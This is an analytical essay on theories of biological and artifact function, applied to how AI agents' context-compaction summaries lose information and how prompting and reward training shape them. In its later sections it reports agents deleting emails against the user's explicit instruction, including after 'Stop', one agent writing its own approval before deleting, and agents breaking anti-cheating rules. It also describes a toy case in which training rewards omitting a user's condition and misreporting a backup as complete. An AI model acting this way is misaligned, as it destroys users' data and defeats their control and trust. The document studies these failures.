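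Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas tie an artifact's function to a *use plan*, the series of actions by which someone is supposed to reach a goal with it. For a kettle, the plan is to fill it, switch it on and wait. Its function is to heat water because that capacity makes the plan work, and because the designers chose the kettle for that capacity, had good reason to believe it could heat water, and told users the plan. An inventor's intention alone is therefore not enough. But the theory requires people to devise a plan and pass it on, so it still has trouble with the totem pole.

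Beth Preston and Eaton explain an artefact's function by its history of copying. Eaton begins with dog breeders, who first favoured the basset hound's long ears because they trapped scent for hunting, and now preserve them because people find them cute. The ears have kept their shape but changed their function. Makers of hammers and forks likewise copy the ones that work, and the effect that leads them to keep copying becomes the function. This account has trouble with Sundback's first zipper, which had no predecessors, and with an amulet against the evil eye, which nobody can have copied for its success, since it doesn't work.

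Preston also lets artifacts have functions in Cummins's sense, but Artiga notes that this doesn't help with the amulet, which doesn't protect anything. *Artifacts and organisms* concludes that neither intentions nor selected effects alone can cover every artifact, so Artiga combines them. An effect is a clear case of a function if people intend it and have also reproduced the artifact because of it, and a marginal case if only one of these is true.

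Software can meet one of the two conditions without meeting the other. Cummins observes that when a designer adds a part to a device, its presence is explained at most by the designer's belief that it will do something, not by its actually doing it. An intention can therefore give a part a function before there is any evidence that the part works, whereas a part can be copied because of its success only after it has had some.

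### Selection without reproduction

The traditional selected-effects theory applies only to things that reproduce or that someone copies. The philosopher Garson considers this restriction arbitrary. Neurons don't reproduce, but some outlast others because of what they do. An infant may learn that a piercing cry attracts its father better than a quieter one, and keep crying that way. In Garson's generalized theory, an activity is a trait's function if it made the trait spread more (differential reproduction) or last longer (differential retention) than its rivals in a population.

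His main argument is that philosophers accept the traditional theory because it explains both why a functional trait exists and how it can malfunction. Differential retention explains the same two things, so he says they should accept it too.

Critics reply that the theory implies rocks have functions. Hard rocks on a beach outlast soft ones because they resist erosion better, so resisting erosion would seem to be the function of their hardness, and a rock that wore away would be malfunctioning. Garson at first answered that selection requires a population whose members affect one another's chances of survival, and rocks lying on a beach don't. Peter Schulte then described rocks tumbling down a mountain and smashing into each other. These rocks do affect one another's chances, but their hardness still has no function.

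Garson now requires the members of a population to be of the same type and to affect one another's prospects by using common resources. Two mice running for one food pellet meet this condition, because whichever eats it leaves less for the other. Tumbling rocks don't, because they use nothing up. But the amendment makes functions depend on what counts as a resource, which is less obvious outside biology.

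Another critic, Harriet Fagerberg, objects that the theory lets one trait have conflicting functions. For example, evolution may have shaped the brain's reward system to pursue food, while learning during a person's lifetime has shaped it to pursue cocaine. Garson accepts this consequence and finds it illuminating. He adds that the traditional theory has the same consequence, since selection can favour a trait in individuals and oppose it in groups.

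### A compactor that drops a file path

Suppose an agent is repairing a payment system. It finds the setting it needs in *live/payments.yaml*, but a folder for tests contains another file called *payments.yaml*. When the history reaches the threshold, the agent shortens the path to "payments.yaml" in its summary, which saves a few tokens. It then searches for the file, opens the test copy and changes the wrong setting.

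It is natural to say that the compactor dropped the path to save space, but this could describe an intention, a result or a history. Three developers might have built compactors that write this same summary:

- Ana told hers to shorten file paths, because she wanted to save space.
- Ben told his to keep everything needed to continue, and it dropped the path anyway.
- Chloe tried twenty prompts, none of which mentioned paths. She kept the one that left the most room for new work, and it did so by dropping paths.

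The theories give different answers when we ask whether saving space is the function of dropping paths.

| Theory | Ana | Ben | Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present benefit | Only if agents do better with the habit | Only if agents do better with the habit | Only if agents do better with the habit |
| Causal role | Yes, in explaining how the agent keeps working | Yes, in the same explanation | Yes, in the same explanation |
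| Designer's intention | Yes | No, it is a malfunction | No, she never considered paths |
| Use plan | Yes, if her plan relies on short paths and she has good reason to think it works | No, his plan relies on complete summaries | No, her plan doesn't involve paths |
| History of copying | Not yet | Not yet | Yes, once developers copy the prompt for this effect |
| Garson's theory | No, it had no rivals | No, it had no rivals | Yes, if the prompts competed for a common resource |

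Chloe's twenty prompts competed for one place in her agent, and Garson's theory applies only if such a place counts as a resource. Her involvement is no obstacle, because he allows that selection by people can confer functions. Her reason for choosing the prompt also matters. If she had kept it because it listed the next steps clearly, and it merely happened to drop paths too, the dropped paths would be a by-product, like the noise a heart makes.

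Even if dropping paths has a function, the wrong edit may still be a failure. Chloe might have kept her prompt both because it saved space and because her agents finished their tasks. The compactor would then have two functions, and in this case saving space interfered with finishing the task. This fits Garson's view that functions can conflict, so finding a function for a loss doesn't settle whether the loss was acceptable.

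Schwartz's point about Jones and his lock also applies to an agent's summaries. The filename "payments.yaml" is accurate enough for a progress report to the user, but not for an agent about to edit the file.

### What carries over without evolution

Schacter's claim about present benefit can apply to a compactor, because it doesn't require a particular history. It may even be easier to test on compactors, since a developer can run the same task with two of them, while nobody can rerun a person's week with a different memory. The evidence has to come from agents, however, because showing that people benefit from remembering the gist doesn't show that software benefits from dropping folders. Anyone making the claim also has to say whose benefit counts. A person's memory serves that person, but shorter summaries might save a developer money while causing a user to lose her files.

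The causal-role version applies to agents so easily that it does little to excuse their errors. Dropping paths helps explain how an agent fits its history into a limited window, but this is true even of Ben's compactor, which did the opposite of what he asked. Eaton repeats Wright's example of a loose nut that falls into an engine and happens to adjust a badly set valve. The nut helps the engine run, but that doesn't show it was in the right place.

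De Brigard infers that memory is working normally from the fact that its errors are frequent and patterned. That inference doesn't transfer to manufactured things. It is already doubtful for memory, and it is weaker for them because one design flaw can produce the same failure in every copy. For example, a compactor that always leaves folders out of its summaries may have a bad prompt.

The claim that an information loss exists because it helped can apply to an AI agent's summaries if some process selected the summarizer for that effect. That process doesn't have to be evolution. Reinforcement learning may qualify, depending on how it works. The evidence would be records of which versions developers tried and why they kept one, which are easier to obtain than records of our ancestors' memories.

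Unlike human memory, an agent's summaries have designers, whose intentions could give an omission a function. For example, a developer can decide in advance to leave out file paths to save space. That makes the omission deliberate but doesn't show that it is beneficial, since an amulet also has an intended function, protecting its wearer, and doesn't perform it.

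## Does prompting or training shape a summarizer as selection shapes a trait?

A loss in an agent's summary has a selected-effects function only if some process kept the summarizer because of that loss. Whether this happens depends on how developers build the summarizer. Some write a prompt by hand, some revise a prompt after watching agents fail, and some train the model on the results of whole tasks. These methods differ in what varies, what survives and which effect determines survival.

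### Prompts written by engineers

The simplest compactor is a general-purpose model following a prompt that an engineer wrote. *CompactionRL* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) prints one that requires nine sections, including the user's request, the errors so far, every user message in the summarized part and the pending tasks. The model must also preserve exact commands and error messages when the work depends on them. *Training Composer for longer horizons* (Cassano and Rush) describes a prompt at Cursor that is thousands of tokens long.

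An engineer keeps one of several drafts of a summarization prompt. Unless she compares how well agents do with each draft, she chooses the one she expects to work. The resulting summaries may then leave things out by design or by accident, but those omissions weren't selected for their effects.

Even a sensible instruction can have an effect that its writer didn't want. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) reproduces the notice that Hermes Agent, a program from Nous Research, puts before each summary. The notice tells the model to treat the summary as background and "NOT as active instructions", and not to fulfil requests mentioned in it. This presumably stops the agent from repeating finished work. But if the summary had preserved Ruth's condition that the agent delete nothing until she confirms, the notice would have given the model a reason to ignore it.

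### Prompts revised after failures

Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ACON*, developed a way to improve the prompt using evidence from agents:

1. An agent attempts a set of training tasks twice, once with its full history and once with compaction.
2. The researchers collect the tasks that it completed with the full history but failed with compaction.
3. For each of these tasks, a language model compares the full history with the compacted one and explains what the compactor should have done differently.
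4. The language model uses these explanations to write several revised prompts.
5. The researchers test the revised prompts on the tasks from step 2 and keep the best one.

AppWorld is a benchmark of tasks in simulated apps for things like payments and music. An agent running on GPT-4.1 completed 56.0% of the tasks with its full history, 43.5% with a general summarization prompt and 51.2% with the revised prompt.

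Step 5 is a small selection process that keeps one of several prompts because agents complete more tasks with it. The variants aren't random, since step 3 suggests what to change, but neither is a breeder's choice of which dogs to mate. Because prompts are selected for task success, this round favours those that restore whatever the agent was missing.

In a second round, meant to make the summaries shorter, the language model reviews runs that succeeded with compaction, identifies what the agent used, and revises the prompt to keep less of the rest. On AppWorld, success rose to 56.5%, but the agent's longest context grew slightly, from an average of 7,170 tokens to 7,330. On OfficeBench, which tests work with documents and email, the longest context shrank from 4,930 tokens to 4,540, but success fell from 74.7% to 72.6%.

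This second round could also remove safeguards. A condition like Ruth's has no visible effect on a successful run that deletes nothing, so a language model looking for unused material might well recommend dropping it.

Comparing whole runs also makes it hard to isolate the effect of one summary, because a run may include several compactions and agents can behave differently even when they start from the same history. Min, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations*, therefore tested 197 compactions one at a time. For each, they restored the apps to their state at the moment of compaction, then continued the task nine times from the new summary and nine times from the agent's context just before compaction, which could already include an older summary. They allowed no further compaction in either case.

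The 15 failed runs contained 67 compactions, of which 43 made no difference to the success rate, 20 lowered it and four raised it. The successful runs contained 130 compactions, of which 27 lowered the success rate. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since each is based on only nine attempts per condition, but a failed run is poor evidence that any particular summary in it was bad. When Min and colleagues revised the prompt using only the compactions that had done measurable harm, agents completed tasks more consistently than with the competing method of prompt revision.

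### Rewarding whole tasks

The third method changes the model itself. In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts tasks, a program scores the results, and training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Cursor trains its coding model Composer this way. Li and colleagues train other models this way, as do Lu, Sun and colleagues (2025) in *Scaling LLM Multi-turn RL with End-to-end Summarization-based Context Management*. In all three projects, the model that does the task also writes the summaries, and compaction happens during training.

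Nobody scores the summaries in these systems. Li and colleagues deliberately left out a reward for summary quality, because a measure designed by hand might not reflect which details the agent will need. Only the final result earns a reward, and it may come many actions after the summary. In simplified form, the reward reaches the summaries as follows:

1. The model attempts the same task several times. Each attempt is a chain in which the model works, writes a summary, continues from that summary and eventually gives a final answer.
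2. A program scores each final answer, giving 1 for success and 0 for failure.
3. Training subtracts the average score from each attempt's score. If two attempts out of eight succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success gets +0.75 and each failure gets −0.25. This number is the attempt's *advantage*.
4. Every token the model wrote in an attempt receives that attempt's advantage, whether the token belongs to an action or a summary. File contents and test results receive nothing, because the model didn't write them.
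5. Training adjusts the weights so that tokens with a positive advantage become more likely in the context where the model wrote them, and tokens with a negative advantage become less likely.

Lu and colleagues prove that crediting summaries in this way is the correct method for increasing the expected reward. Without the subtraction in step 3, which mainly reduces noise, their result is:

∇J = E[ R × ( Σ ∇ log π(action | context) + Σ ∇ log π(summary | context) ) ]

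Here J is the expected reward, R is the score of one attempt, and π is the probability the model gives to an action or a summary, given its context. ∇ is the change in the weights that increases a quantity fastest, and E is an average over attempts. The first sum covers all the actions, including the final answer, the second covers all the summaries, and both are multiplied by the same R.

Suppose the agent repairing the payment system succeeds when its summaries give the full path *live/payments.yaml* and fails when they give only the filename. Training will make the full path more likely, along with every other word in the successful summaries, including irrelevant remarks. Training needs many attempts to favor the path over the remarks, because irrelevant remarks will appear about as often in failures as in successes. The compactions that Min and colleagues tested suggest there is a lot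 of noise to average out, although their models' weights stayed fixed.

CompactionRL assigns credit more finely. It uses one attempt per task and a second network, the *critic*, which predicts the score at each point from the context available to the model. A token's credit depends on how the outcome compares with these predictions.

The method also gives earlier summaries less credit for the final reward. Training handles the stretches between compactions separately, and each stretch ends with the shared reward, so an early summary would otherwise be credited as if it came just before the success. Li and colleagues therefore multiply the credit in each stretch by (γλ)^N, where N is the number of tokens the model wrote in later stretches and γλ is slightly less than 1. Without this correction, the larger of their two models solved 63.0% of one set of coding tasks instead of 66.4%.

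*AutoCompact* (2026) also trains the model to decide when to compact, with task success as the only signal. According to Li and colleagues, *ReSum* (2025) trains an agent to work from summaries but doesn't train the summarizer. This training can change how the agent uses a summary, but it can't select what the summarizer leaves out.

### What training changed

Cassano and Rush report that training Composer halved the error caused by compaction, compared with Cursor's long hand-written prompt. Composer's summaries averaged about 1,000 tokens, against more than 5,000 with that prompt, and it needed little more instruction than "Please summarize the conversation". These are Cursor's own claims, based on an internal benchmark.

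Li and colleagues used two public benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified (real software problems from open-source projects) and Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks). Their figures differ between versions of the paper. According to the latest abstract, the open model GLM-4.5-Air scored 66.4% on the first benchmark and 26.2% on the second after training, 6.6 and 4.9 points higher than the base model with compaction. The smaller GLM-4.7-Flash scored 56.0% and 20.2%, gains of 5.5 and 6.7 points.

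The SWE-bench scores come from a sample of 200 tasks. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) notes that OpenAI stopped reporting results on this benchmark after finding evidence that leading models could reproduce solutions from memory. Memorization probably affects the scores more than the gap between two versions of the same model.

Better summaries account for only part of the gain. Li and colleagues trained another version of each model that practised with compaction but was not rewarded for its summaries. On SWE-bench Verified, this version of GLM-4.5-Air scored 64.5%, achieving 4.7 of the 6.6 points gained. On Terminal-Bench, it scored 21.7%, barely above the base model's 21.3%, so nearly all of the gain on that benchmark depended on rewarding the summaries.

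### Is reward training a selection process?

Reward training has much of what Garson's theory requires, because a habit persists in training as a result of what it did. The model's attempts vary because it chooses tokens partly at random, and some summaries lead to success more often than others. When Li and colleagues changed only the model that summarized for an agent, the agent's success rate on SWE-bench Verified ranged from 49.0% to 55.5%.

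The habits also compete. The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to one, so making one token more likely makes others less likely. Whether probability counts as a common resource in Garson's sense is debatable. Still, a token's credit depends on its attempt's score minus the average score. This resembles a standard equation from evolutionary biology, in which a type's share of a population grows in proportion to its fitness minus the average fitness.

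Garson's example of the infant who learns to cry piercingly is the closest parallel. No single cry survives or has descendants, but the infant keeps the tendency to cry that way because doing so brought the father. A trained model's tendency to write full paths could last for a similar reason.

The case against calling this selection is that training changes one set of weights and has no reproducing population. Cursor updates all of Composer 2's weights together and never trains on the same task prompt twice. Training uses each summary to calculate an adjustment and then discards the summary, so no summary competes again or leaves copies. Evolution also has no counterpart to this calculation, which indicates which way to change the weights, because genetic mutations carry no information about what would be an improvement.

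This objection works against the traditional selected-effects theory, which requires reproduction or copying. It is weaker against Garson's theory, which allows differential retention. A critic could still deny that the possible outputs of one model form a population.

Developers do copy a model's weights when they deploy it, and they copy training methods that work. CompactionRL became part of GLM-5.2's training, and *Occamy-1.0* (2026) follows the same approach for another model. If developers adopt the method because it helps agents finish tasks, then helping agents finish tasks is its function even on the traditional theory.

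Training doesn't give every omission in a model's summaries a function. An omission can become more common because it happened to appear in successful attempts, or because training for some other habit changed the same weights. Useful traits that evolve by natural selection also have by-products, partly because an animal's genes largely survive or are lost together.

Other omissions may predate the training, since GLM-4.5-Air could write summaries before Li and colleagues gave it 100 steps of reward training. To show that training selected a habit of dropping file paths, a developer would have to find that the habit became more common during training because dropping paths helped the agent succeed.

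### Does training favour losing information?

When the reward depends only on task success, leaving out a detail does not directly increase the reward, but it can help by making room for other text or removing a distraction.

In Li and colleagues' experiment, GLM-4.5-Air's summaries grew longer and more detailed during training when they received credit, and shorter when they didn't. If the model's original omissions had been helping it on balance, training should have kept them or added more. The growth suggests that at least some of the omissions had been lowering its success rate.

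Longer summaries aren't always better, so Li and colleagues also asked Claude Opus 5 to rate summaries from 79 tasks on a scale from 0 to 5. The trained model's summaries averaged 3.52, compared with 3.30 for those of a model given reward training without compaction. The largest difference was in preserving the task's requirements and constraints, where the trained model scored 4.00 and the other model 3.67. The overall difference may be very small, since its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.02 to 0.42.

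Composer's short summaries seem to suggest the opposite, but Cassano and Rush compared them with the output of a prompt that required nearly a dozen sections. They don't report whether Composer's own summaries became shorter during training.

Developers can also reward brevity directly. Composer 2's reward includes a penalty that rises with the amount of thinking, tool use and the number of turns. Cursor doesn't list summaries among the things it counts, so any pressure on their length may be indirect. Kang and colleagues express the trade-off as maximizing the expected task reward minus λ times the cost of the context. A larger λ justifies giving up more task success to save the same number of tokens. If an omission survives because of such a penalty, its function is to save tokens, which benefits whoever pays for them.

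None of these rewards directly penalizes distortion. A false sentence in a summary lowers the model's reward only if it makes the attempt fail or take longer, and training rewards a false sentence that leads to a quick success.

### When the reward and the user's interest diverge

Suppose a developer trains an agent on tasks like Ruth's, using a program that scores each attempt 1 if 200 GB is free at the end and 0 otherwise. In one attempt, the agent omits her condition from its summary and describes old-backup as a complete copy. It then deletes the folder and scores 1. In another attempt, the agent keeps the condition in its summary, so it stops and asks for confirmation. If nobody answers, it scores 0. Training will then make such omissions and distortions more common.

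When an agent in CompactionRL resumes work after compaction, it gets a fixed instruction to continue "without asking any further questions". That makes sense for the benchmark, because automated coding tasks usually have no user to ask, but it would be bad for Ruth's agent to learn not to ask questions.

The interests can diverge even if the program counts an unauthorized deletion as a failure. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (Colaco and Lahjouji, 2026) describes compaction as minimizing the expected loss on a task within a limited memory budget. By that standard, a line belongs in a summary only if it lowers the expected loss enough to warrant the space it takes.

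The following toy calculation, with invented numbers, shows how this can go wrong. A line is worth keeping if

p × L > v

where p is the chance that the line will matter, L is the reward lost if it matters and is missing, and v is the expected reward from whatever else could fill the space.

Suppose Ruth's condition has a 1 in 500 chance of mattering, and leaving it out when it matters fails the task and loses a reward of 1. Keeping it is then worth 1/500 × 1 = 0.002. If the content it displaces is worth 0.005, training that maximizes reward teaches the summarizer to drop the condition.

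If losing her files would harm Ruth 50 times as much as a failed task, keeping the condition is worth 1/500 × 50 = 0.1 to her. That is 20 times the value of the displaced content, so she would want the summary to keep the condition.

With the other numbers unchanged, Ruth would want the line kept even for a smaller harm, as long as it was more than 2.5 times as bad as a failed task. If the harm were 50 times as bad, she would want to keep any line with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of mattering, while the training would reward keeping only lines with more than a 1 in 200 chance. A summarizer that did what its training rewarded would drop the lines between those two figures and so fail its user.

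Actual training wouldn't follow the formula exactly. The larger model in CompactionRL learned from 11,092 attempts, so a line that matters once in 500 attempts would have mattered in about 22 of them, too few for the model to learn much about it. The model might still keep the line if it learned a general habit of preserving users' conditions from tasks where they matter more often. Developers could also raise the penalty for unauthorized deletion to 50, which would make the calculation match Ruth's interests, but they would have to foresee the harm and include tasks in which it can happen.

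Natural selection rewards reproductive success, not accuracy, concern for others, or the happiness of the person remembering. An animal that remembers a waterhole as more dangerous than it was may miss a few drinks but avoid being eaten, so selection can favour the exaggeration. Someone who misremembers a quarrel in his own favour may benefit at the other person's expense. Schacter classed the persistence of unwanted memories as an adaptation, and a frightening memory that never fades might keep someone safe while making her miserable.

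Human memory and trained summarizers therefore both come from processes that can favor harmful errors. But people usually suffer some of the harm from their own memory errors, and selection could act against errors that reduced our ancestors' chances of having descendants. If Ruth loses her files, the loss doesn't change the weights of the model that wrote the summary unless someone reports it and a developer uses the report in training.

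## What catches a false memory, and what catches a false summary?

Training can leave potentially harmful errors in an agent's summaries, but they do harm only if nobody corrects them in time. People correct many of their false memories with the help of friends, relatives, diaries, photographs and receipts. If agents have equally effective checks, a summarizer could make a fair number of mistakes without anyone losing files.

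### Corrections from people and records

Suppose Nadia is sure she paid for a dinner in Lisbon, and Omar, who was with her, remembers paying for it himself. She can check her memory against his or against her bank statement. The statement is the better check, because the bank records payments when they are made and nothing Nadia or Omar says later can change the record. Omar formed his memory separately from hers, but if he hears Nadia tell the story several times, he may start to remember it her way.

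Other people's accounts can also introduce errors. In Devitt and Foster's experiment with the video of a theft, the accurate details in the written account seemed to help participants, but the inaccurate ones misled them, and participants had no way to tell which to trust.

Learning that a source was false doesn't always correct the memory errors it caused. In the study by Edelson and colleagues, some of the errors that participants picked up from other people's supposed answers persisted even after they learned that the answers had been random.

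A check is therefore most useful when it is independent of the memory it checks. Suppose two witnesses are each wrong one time in ten. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong only one time in a hundred. If the second witness simply repeats the first, both will be wrong one time in ten, so asking the second adds nothing.

### Remembering as a way to vouch for a claim

Mahr and Csibra (2016), in *Why Do We Remember?*, go further and argue that episodic memory is for dealing with other people. We usually keep our conclusions and forget how we reached them, since storing the reasons for every belief would take far too much memory. But we need reasons when we want someone else to believe us. An episodic memory records that we experienced the event ourselves, and they think this helps us judge which claims we can personally vouch for.

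In their example, John and Jenny are out for a walk when Jenny worries that they left the oven on. John says, "I remember that we turned it off." This is more reassuring than "We turned it off", because John is claiming first-hand knowledge and taking responsibility for being right. If he is wrong, Jenny will trust him less next time. Someone who passes on second-hand information takes on less responsibility. If Hanna says Mary told her that Mark missed the party, Hanna is responsible only for whether Mary said so. About a quarter of known languages mark this kind of difference grammatically.

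Mahr and Csibra offer this as an alternative to the view that episodic memory serves to imagine the future. They argue that if imagining the future were its only purpose, it would be an accident that people often remember the past accurately. They also point to amnesic patients who can't recall past episodes but can still make decisions about the future. That evidence is less decisive, because many amnesic patients also have trouble imagining the future. Mahr and Csibra use memory's features to infer which tasks it was probably selected for, but they make no claim about its evolutionary history, so they don't meet Schwartz's demand for evidence that it is an adaptation.

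Even if vouching for claims isn't the function of episodic memory, vouching still gives people a reason to be careful. A false memory of turning off the oven would hurt John's reputation and might lead to a kitchen fire, so it is in his interest to ask himself whether he really remembers turning it off or is only assuming he did.

The same incentive can also produce errors. Mahr and Csibra suggest that because "I remember" is so persuasive, people may sometimes benefit from treating second-hand information as their own experience. This might explain some cases in which witnesses claim to have seen a misleading detail they only learned about afterwards.

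### When human checks fail

Eyewitness testimony shows how these checks can all fail at once. A witness may sincerely remember a green car because a bystander called the blue one green. A jury has good reason to take first-hand testimony seriously, and she sounds like someone who saw the car because she did see it. Concern for her reputation won't lead her to correct the mistake, since she doesn't know she is wrong. If the bystander testifies too, the two accounts will agree because the bystander's mistake shaped her memory. Unless a camera recorded the car, the court may have nothing independent to compare them with.

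The witness might catch the error herself. The philosopher Kourken Michaelian has proposed that people keep memory reliable by monitoring where each remembered detail came from. Mahr and Csibra object that we have no reason to expect this monitoring to be more reliable than remembering. Their objection seems too strong, because a check can help without being more reliable than what it checks, as long as it makes different mistakes. But a witness who examines her own memory is working from the same altered material, so her check is much less independent than a photograph would be.

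### What an agent can check

An agent has some checks of its own. In Ruth's case, the agent, or Ruth herself, could discover the missing condition and the false claim that old-backup is a complete copy in three places:

- **The files.** The agent can compare old-backup with the cloud again and find out whether the copy is complete. But Ruth gave her condition in a message, so no amount of searching the shared drive will turn it up.
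- **The archived transcript.** If the program saved the full history, it contains both Ruth's condition and the partial comparison. The agent has to open it, however, and nothing in the summary suggests that anything is missing.
- **Ruth.** She knows exactly what she asked for. But she probably sees what the agent does and not the summary it works from, so she may learn of the omission only when the folder is gone.

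Each of these is independent of the summary, so it could be a good check on it. Whether one catches an error depends on what it contains and whether anyone consults it in time.

### Long tasks with files to go back to

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) measured how agents cope with compaction when they can go back to files, in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*. They ran all the agents in OpenCode, an open-source program for coding agents, so that differences between programs couldn't affect the comparison. Three of the models, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, have context windows of about a million tokens. The fourth, GPT-5.3-Codex, is older and has a window of 400,000.

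The agents worked on tasks from three benchmarks:

- *PaperBench* asks an agent to write the code needed to reproduce a machine-learning paper. Salle and colleagues used three papers.
- *ProgramBench* asks an agent to rebuild a piece of software from its documentation and a copy that it can run but not read. They used two programs for the main comparison.
- *PostTrainBench* gives an agent ten hours to improve a small language model by training it further. They used two models and three tests of improvement.

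They ran each task twice in every configuration and varied the compaction threshold from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. The lower threshold forces an agent to work from summaries much more often. At 160,000 tokens, the two GPT models compacted 15 to 28 times per run on average, compared with twice or less at 380,000.

This made little difference to the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.38 on PaperBench at the lowest threshold, compared with about 0.60 at 260,000 tokens and above, but its ProgramBench scores stayed roughly flat. The PostTrainBench results varied too much to support a conclusion, and Gemini compacted so rarely that its results provide little evidence about compaction.

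With two runs per task, a PaperBench score for one model at one threshold is based on about six runs, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. The scores also include only runs that produced a valid submission. Still, the results suggest that some recent models can lose their history many times and continue working almost as well as before.

Salle and colleagues then compared five ways of compacting at the 160,000-token threshold. The baseline was an ordinary summary written by the agent's own model. The alternatives were clearing old tool outputs in addition to summarizing, saving the full history to disk before summarizing, removing the model's earlier reasoning first, and having the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 write the summary. None clearly beat the baseline. Removing the reasoning and using Haiku each lowered GPT-5.4's PaperBench score from 0.59 to 0.43, but neither clearly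 hurt Claude Opus 4.6.

The saved history is the agent's counterpart to a diary. When the program saved the history and mentioned its location in the summary, PaperBench scores for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 stayed close to the baseline, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. One likely reason the history didn't help is that the agents already had most of what they needed in their own files. Another is that an agent has to think to look in the history. It can search for an error message it knows it has forgotten, but it has no reason to search for a rule that its summary omits.

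The authors call these benchmarks *compaction-friendly* because the goal never changes, no user intervenes, and the agent's progress stays on disk. Compaction does much more damage when the answer depends on the whole history. Salle and colleagues cite an earlier result in which an agent using compaction scored 70.5 on a web-research benchmark but only 0.1 on a task whose answer depends on almost every line of the input.

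### The rules that files don't contain

ProgramBench also lets researchers see what happens to instructions the agent can't recover from its files. The opening message gives three rules against cheating: don't copy the original program, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. After compaction, the agent keeps a rule only if the summary repeats it.

The first summary omitted an average of 0.92 of the three rules, and the tenth omitted 1.93. Each summary builds on the last, so a rule that has disappeared is unlikely to come back. Some of the increase may also come from a change in the mix of models, because the GPT models compacted more often than Claude Opus 4.6 and omitted more rules per summary. GPT-5.3-Codex's summaries omitted an average of 2.73 rules, GPT-5.4's 1.76 and Claude Opus 4.6's 0.51. The summarization prompt explicitly asked for constraints that should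 persist.

Another model, Claude Sonnet 5, judged whether each rule was present. One author labelled 110 summaries without seeing the model's judgments, and the two mostly agreed. Where they disagreed, the model had usually counted a rule as present when the author had not, so the true losses may be slightly larger.

Salle and colleagues examined 44 real coding sessions with users from a dataset called SWE-chat. A model extracted 269 constraints that users had given before a compaction and checked whether the next summary kept them. It classified 19% as lost, while a second model from another company classified 24.5% as lost.

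Summaries lost only 6.2% of requirements for what to build, but 35.9% of instructions about how to work, such as pausing for review between phases, and 36.8% of limits on what the agent could touch. Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary focuses on the information needed to continue the task. The agent can continue without a rule such as "don't touch the billing code", but the rule is necessary for doing the task correctly. This fits the toy calculation about rewards, in which a condition that rarely affects success isn't worth the space it takes.

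The files can therefore reveal only some of the errors in a summary. If a summary omits that a page needs a search box, the agent may find the half-finished search box in the code, but the code won't show that the user wanted to review each change.

### Does losing a rule lead to breaking it?

An agent may never get the chance to break a rule that its summary omits, or may behave well without it. Salle and colleagues looked at 1,660 compactions in ProgramBench runs where agents hadn't cheated before their first compaction, and checked whether the agent broke each rule before the next one. Agents broke 0.6% of the rules that the summary had dropped and 0.3% of those it had kept. In the real sessions, they broke 7 of the 24 dropped constraints that came up again (29%) and 26 of the 137 kept ones (19%). Both differences are in the expected direction but could easily be due to chance.

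Compaction also can't explain most of the cheating by Claude Opus 4.6. Ten of its 12 rule-breaking runs broke a rule before any compaction, typically within about the first 30 steps.

A further calculation gave every run that broke a rule a score of zero. The ordinary scores stayed about the same however often a run had compacted, but the adjusted scores fell from 0.03 below each task's average with no compactions to 0.28 below it with 32 or more. A developer who looked only at the ordinary scores would therefore miss the violations. The drop doesn't show that lost rules caused them, because longer runs have more compactions and more opportunities to cheat.

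### The inbox that an agent deleted

In a better-known case from February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, asked an agent running on OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, to suggest which emails she could archive or delete. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she added "don't action until I tell you to". The agent deleted hundreds of emails anyway, and Goldman (2026) reported that Yue lost the entire inbox. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer. The agent had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction. She concluded that the summary had lost her instruction.

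Her explanation is plausible but may be incomplete. The screenshots that Willison describes show the agent continuing after she wrote "Stop don't do anything", an instruction that the earlier compaction could not have removed. Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails* quotes a later exchange in which she asked whether the agent remembered her rule, and it replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." Her question had just repeated the rule, so the agent could have given this answer, which seems to contradict her explanation, even if its summary had dropped the rule. Its claim to remember is therefore hardly evidence that the summary kept the rule, whereas Jenny can take John's claim to remember the oven as evidence.

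The incident prompted an experiment by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*. This is an earlier title of the study that found compactors kept 17% of side constraints. An earlier version also seems to have used the name COMPINT for its set of tests, now called CONPACT.

The experiment worked as follows:

1. The researchers built an inbox of 460 emails and gave an agent tools to list, read and delete them. The agent ran on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI.
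2. A scripted user asked it to go through the whole inbox and suggest deletions, but not to act until told. Nothing in the program stopped the agent from deleting emails without permission.
3. When the history passed 100,000 tokens, the same model summarized it, using the summarization prompt from OpenClaw. The researchers collected 20 such summaries.
4. They continued from each summary five times, each time with a different phrase such as "Keep going". This made 100 sessions, and the user never approved a deletion in any of them.

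The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but it deleted emails afterwards in 30 of them. The result from before compaction comes from only 20 separate runs, because groups of five sessions shared the same history up to that point.

The agent deleted emails in two of the 25 sessions where the summary had kept the constraint (8%) and in 28 of the other 75 (37%). This difference is much larger than the one Salle and colleagues found, perhaps because the task itself led towards the forbidden action. An agent can rebuild a program without going online, but when the summary drops the words "don't act" from a request about deleting emails, the agent has little left to do except delete them. In one session that Wang and colleagues describe, the summary had turned the request for suggestions into a task of deleting promotions and spam.

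They then repeated the 100 continuations with the constraint added to the user's first message after compaction. This time the agent deleted emails in 13 sessions instead of 30. Since the summaries and the inbox were the same, this is good evidence that the missing constraint caused many of the deletions. But a correction isn't always enough. In one failure, the agent wrote its own statement of approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the delete tool at the same time.

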